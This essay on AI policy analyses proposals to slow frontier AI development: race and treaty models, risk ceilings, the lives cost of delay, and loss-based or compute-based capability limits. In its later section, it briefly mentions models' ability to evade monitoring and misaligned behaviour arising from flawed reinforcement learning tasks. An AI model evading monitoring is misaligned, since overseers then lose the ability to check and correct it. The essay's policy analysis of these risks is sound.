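Slowing down uses up the budget less quickly than stopping does. In Gan's fuller model, which includes growing computing power and AI's help with research, the rival's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. The leader can therefore cut its research share from 50% to about 0.9% without the rival ever overtaking it. If the leader cuts its share to 0.5%, the rival can overtake it after about 20 months.

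These results assume that the rival is weak on its own. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. By Gan's square-root rule, a ninth of the computing power gives a third of the speed, not 13%. The leader would then need a research share of at least 5.6% to be sure of staying ahead, which is still a drastic cut from 50%. With equal computing power, the rival would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Parrack acknowledges that the American advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or matter less if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate.

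Slowing the leader also slows a rival that copies it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that the American models available for Chinese companies to steal or distil (train their own models on the outputs of) would be less capable.

### Does a pause by one country make the world safer?

In Gan's model, a pause that stays within the budget makes the leader safer even if its rival keeps racing. If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone stops for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the probability falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% it reaches if both stop. The leader also stays in first place, so the argument against restraint fails in this case.

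A cap on the monthly risk a leading developer may create, or a rule that its researchers must use older AI models, makes the leader's own AI safer but raises the risk for the world. Both slow the leader mainly near the end of development, when the rival can catch up using very capable models of its own. Rules that reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety do less of this harm because they spread the delay over the whole period.

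The favourable result depends heavily on the assumption that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other, for example by defending itself against the other's AI. Without that assumption, the winner's care makes little difference, because the loser may still build dangerous AI. If both countries stop for 24 months, the probability of catastrophe is 7% with the assumption and 79% without it.

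### When a risk limit and a deadline conflict

An extra year is useful only if safety research can achieve enough in it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator that promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month. The regulator also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't catch up. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the developer has 30 months in all.

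Without any new protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. The developer would have to halve the danger 5.8 times to get below the ceiling. If it put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, so the whole reduction would take at least 17.2 months.

That fits into 30 months only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. At half the assumed productivity, it would take 34 months, and under any rule the regulator would have to accept either more danger or the loss of the lead.

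Gan also describes a plan that could work, in which the developer first does only safety research, then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed. Because computing power doubles every six months, a developer that starts a year late has four times as many chips. It can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. The developer can keep both promises under this plan if safety research is at least about 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

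Under this version of the plan, customers lose all of the value of AI services for the first two years, and 13% of the value over five years. A company with no income for two years would probably need government support. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss to customers begins with 7.5 months of safety research, and they lose only 4.1% of the value over five years.

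The regulator has to make its promises before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Amodei is optimistic because researchers can learn far more about what can go wrong from current models than from earlier ones, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. They could therefore agree on the size of the American lead and still disagree about whether it leaves enough time for safety research.

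### What people lose by waiting

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A delay that lets safety research catch up could therefore also lead to more deaths from disease.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to save lives on average. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI will eventually prevent half of these deaths, and that delaying its development by a year postpones this by a year. The delay then leads to 30 million additional deaths, or a little under 0.4% of everyone alive. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cause more than 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay therefore saves lives on average if it lowers the probability of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage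 points. For a six-week delay, the threshold is about 0.04 points.

The result depends mainly on the initial risk. At the 75% risk in Gan's scenario, even a modest improvement in safety would justify a year's delay. If the risk were 0.1%, even eliminating it would not justify that delay. The calculation probably overstates the harm of waiting, because existing models remain available during a delay and new medicines still need trials. But it leaves out the economic growth that a delay would postpone, which could lift many people out of poverty.

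In a 2024 paper on growth and existential risk, Charles Jones found that the risk worth accepting for AI's benefits depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people who are already rich. If it loses value quickly, faster growth justifies little risk, but longer and healthier lives justify much more.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the strongest case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing AI that far surpasses people to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today will die without radically better medicine. Counting only the interests of existing people, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But in many of his examples, it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, so that researchers can study the actual system.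 Gan similarly compares the safety that a month of waiting adds with the danger people face during that month.

Bostrom's conclusion changes if future generations count. Extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a year's delay would only postpone some of the benefits, so a much smaller reduction in risk would justify waiting. Someone who is ill now could reasonably object to dying for the sake of people who may never exist. Better forecasts won't settle how much weight future people deserve, because that is a moral question.

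### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

If safety needs more time than the leader's budget allows, the leader has to persuade its rival to slow down too. Many people think this is impossible because they see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by advancing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither advanced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes two sceptics who doubt that a treaty would last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the temptation to break out of it would be too great. Hunter Ash argues that a country that had stopped could not retaliate once its rival's AI was running, so deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%."

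The essay answers with a simple model. If nobody builds superintelligent AI, both sides get 0. If one side builds it, there is a probability q that it loses control and both sides suffer a loss D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses the same amount. A side whose rival has stopped therefore expects (1 − q) × W − q × D from building. This is negative, so the side prefers to stop as well, when

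q > W ÷ (W + D)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold probability of doom is 50%, as Ash claims. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to stop if the other stops and race if the other races. Each side then needs assurance that the other will stop more than it needs a threat of punishment, because neither gains by cheating.

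In a stag hunt, a developer that stops while its rival races still gets the worst outcome. Each side also acts on its own estimate of the danger, so a government that puts it at 1% may want to race even if the true figure is 30%.

Gan's model of an agreement between two countries assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In Gan's example, a country gets the following values before paying for inspections:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
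|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The payoff of 3.2 is based on an assumed 20% risk of catastrophe when only one country advances. If that risk were above 34%, advancing alone would be worth less than 2.5, and Gan's example would become a stag hunt. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how large the risk is, which governments and experts disagree about.

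### How long an agreement can last

In a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors have to make secret development unattractive. At the start of Gan's agreement, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. A 32% chance of discovery in that time is enough to remove the expected gain from cheating, because the leader would restart development on discovering it and the follower would end up in a race. With that chance of discovery, a follower that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time, so a nervous government might want much better inspections.

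The agreement becomes harder to keep as computing power grows. A secret project needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts a year into the pause, but only 5.7 months if it starts after two years, so inspectors have to find it faster, which costs more. In Gan's example, the necessary inspections cost more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. If both countries also do the same amount of verified safety research, the agreement can last until month 25.5. If instead inspections cost half as much as in the basic example, it can last until month 31.8. If they cost twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start.

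Gan chose the countries' values and the cost of inspections for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. But they suggest a problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. That pause is nearly twice as long as Gan's agreement lasts, even when inspections cost half as much. The catch-up time shrinks because computing power keeps growing, so a limit on new chips would deal with the cause.

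### Amodei's five principles

Common rules within one country are easier to reach than a treaty, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now say they want them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what Amodei wants American law to contain:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they begin training a leading model or start using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
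- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test these models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every leading developer has to accept embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a new model may help develop the next one.
- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

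Risk assessments and evaluators would make developers check their work but leave them free to race. The power to block a training run could slow development, depending on how often the government used it. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process, which would have prevented an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. The last two principles would slow every developer directly, but Amodei's proposal to moderate the industry's pace doesn't yet include a number.

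Amodei answers the objection about China by proposing to slow Chinese developers too, through export controls, limits on remote access to data centres, better security and action against distillation. Lifland replies that the American lead is still far too short for the years of work he thinks necessary. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions, and that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

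Political support is uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's objections

On 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one, which makes the proposal a conditional pause rule for the whole industry. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair until OpenAI says where the first limit lies and who decides whether a developer may pass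 it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as one measure. It reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely possibilities. Developers already track pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

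Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most serious is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. His example, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's scale of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

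*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares o3 with GPT-4o, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 on the Epoch index, 22 points lower than o3. At the index's trend rate, 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress, and a limit based only on loss would have allowed all of it.

Kaplan also worries that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never uses the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

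Kaplan's last concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore fail to slow AI down and also make it more dangerous.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think a flawed common limit would give developers something to improve. They mainly worry that researchers would keep finding better methods during the pause, which a thief could use while the limit was still in force. If the limit later ended, developers could use all of these methods at once and catch up to nearly the level they would have reached without it.

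Kaplan wants developers to also measure a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These would cover most of what loss doesn't measure, but each is harder to determine than loss and harder to compare between companies.

A limit on computing power avoids the need to measure capability. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping capability research at 15% of each developer's computing power, with auditors verifying how developers use their chips. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay very rapid AI-driven progress by a year. Gan's arrival formula gives about seven months if developers would otherwise use 50% of their computing power for this research. The 15% cap is also well above the 5.6% share that would keep a leader ahead of a rival with a ninth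 of its chips. Of the quantified proposals, this one seems to offer the longest delay with the least risk of losing the lead, although developers could still disguise capability research as safety work.

### No slowdown, or a ban

Some people reject all these limits. Many think the danger is small or speculative, as Marc Andreessen does, and see large benefits in moving fast. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a sharp slowdown could also hurt people who have never used it. Others doubt that governments would regulate well. Partly for that reason, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* leaves open whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, though it favours pacing. It recommends preparing now and targeting only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm.

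Opponents of any slowdown need to be very confident that the risk is small. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is negligible, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is as high as 20%, should still estimate the average risk at 2%. By the rough calculation of lives, removing about a fifth of that risk would justify a year's delay. Opponents have a stronger case against delays that wouldn't improve safety, such as a pause during which developers only wait.

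Others want to stop altogether. A 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports building it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Lifland's short-run position is similar. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to reach an international deal. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China, which is a national version of an escape clause.

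Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first and because he thinks developers can make it safe. The risk that an authoritarian state gets ahead is a good objection to a ban that binds only one country, but not to one that China also accepts. The real dispute is over whether developers can make AI safe, since a short slowdown is enough only if researchers can solve that problem quickly.

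Supporters of a ban also have an answer to agreements weakening over time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, has proposed a treaty that would limit both the largest training runs and research into better training methods. If researchers found no new methods and countries added few new chips, a secret project would not catch up any faster in the fifth year than in the first. But inspectors would have to monitor researchers' work as well as data centres, and a few researchers are much easier to hide than a data centre.
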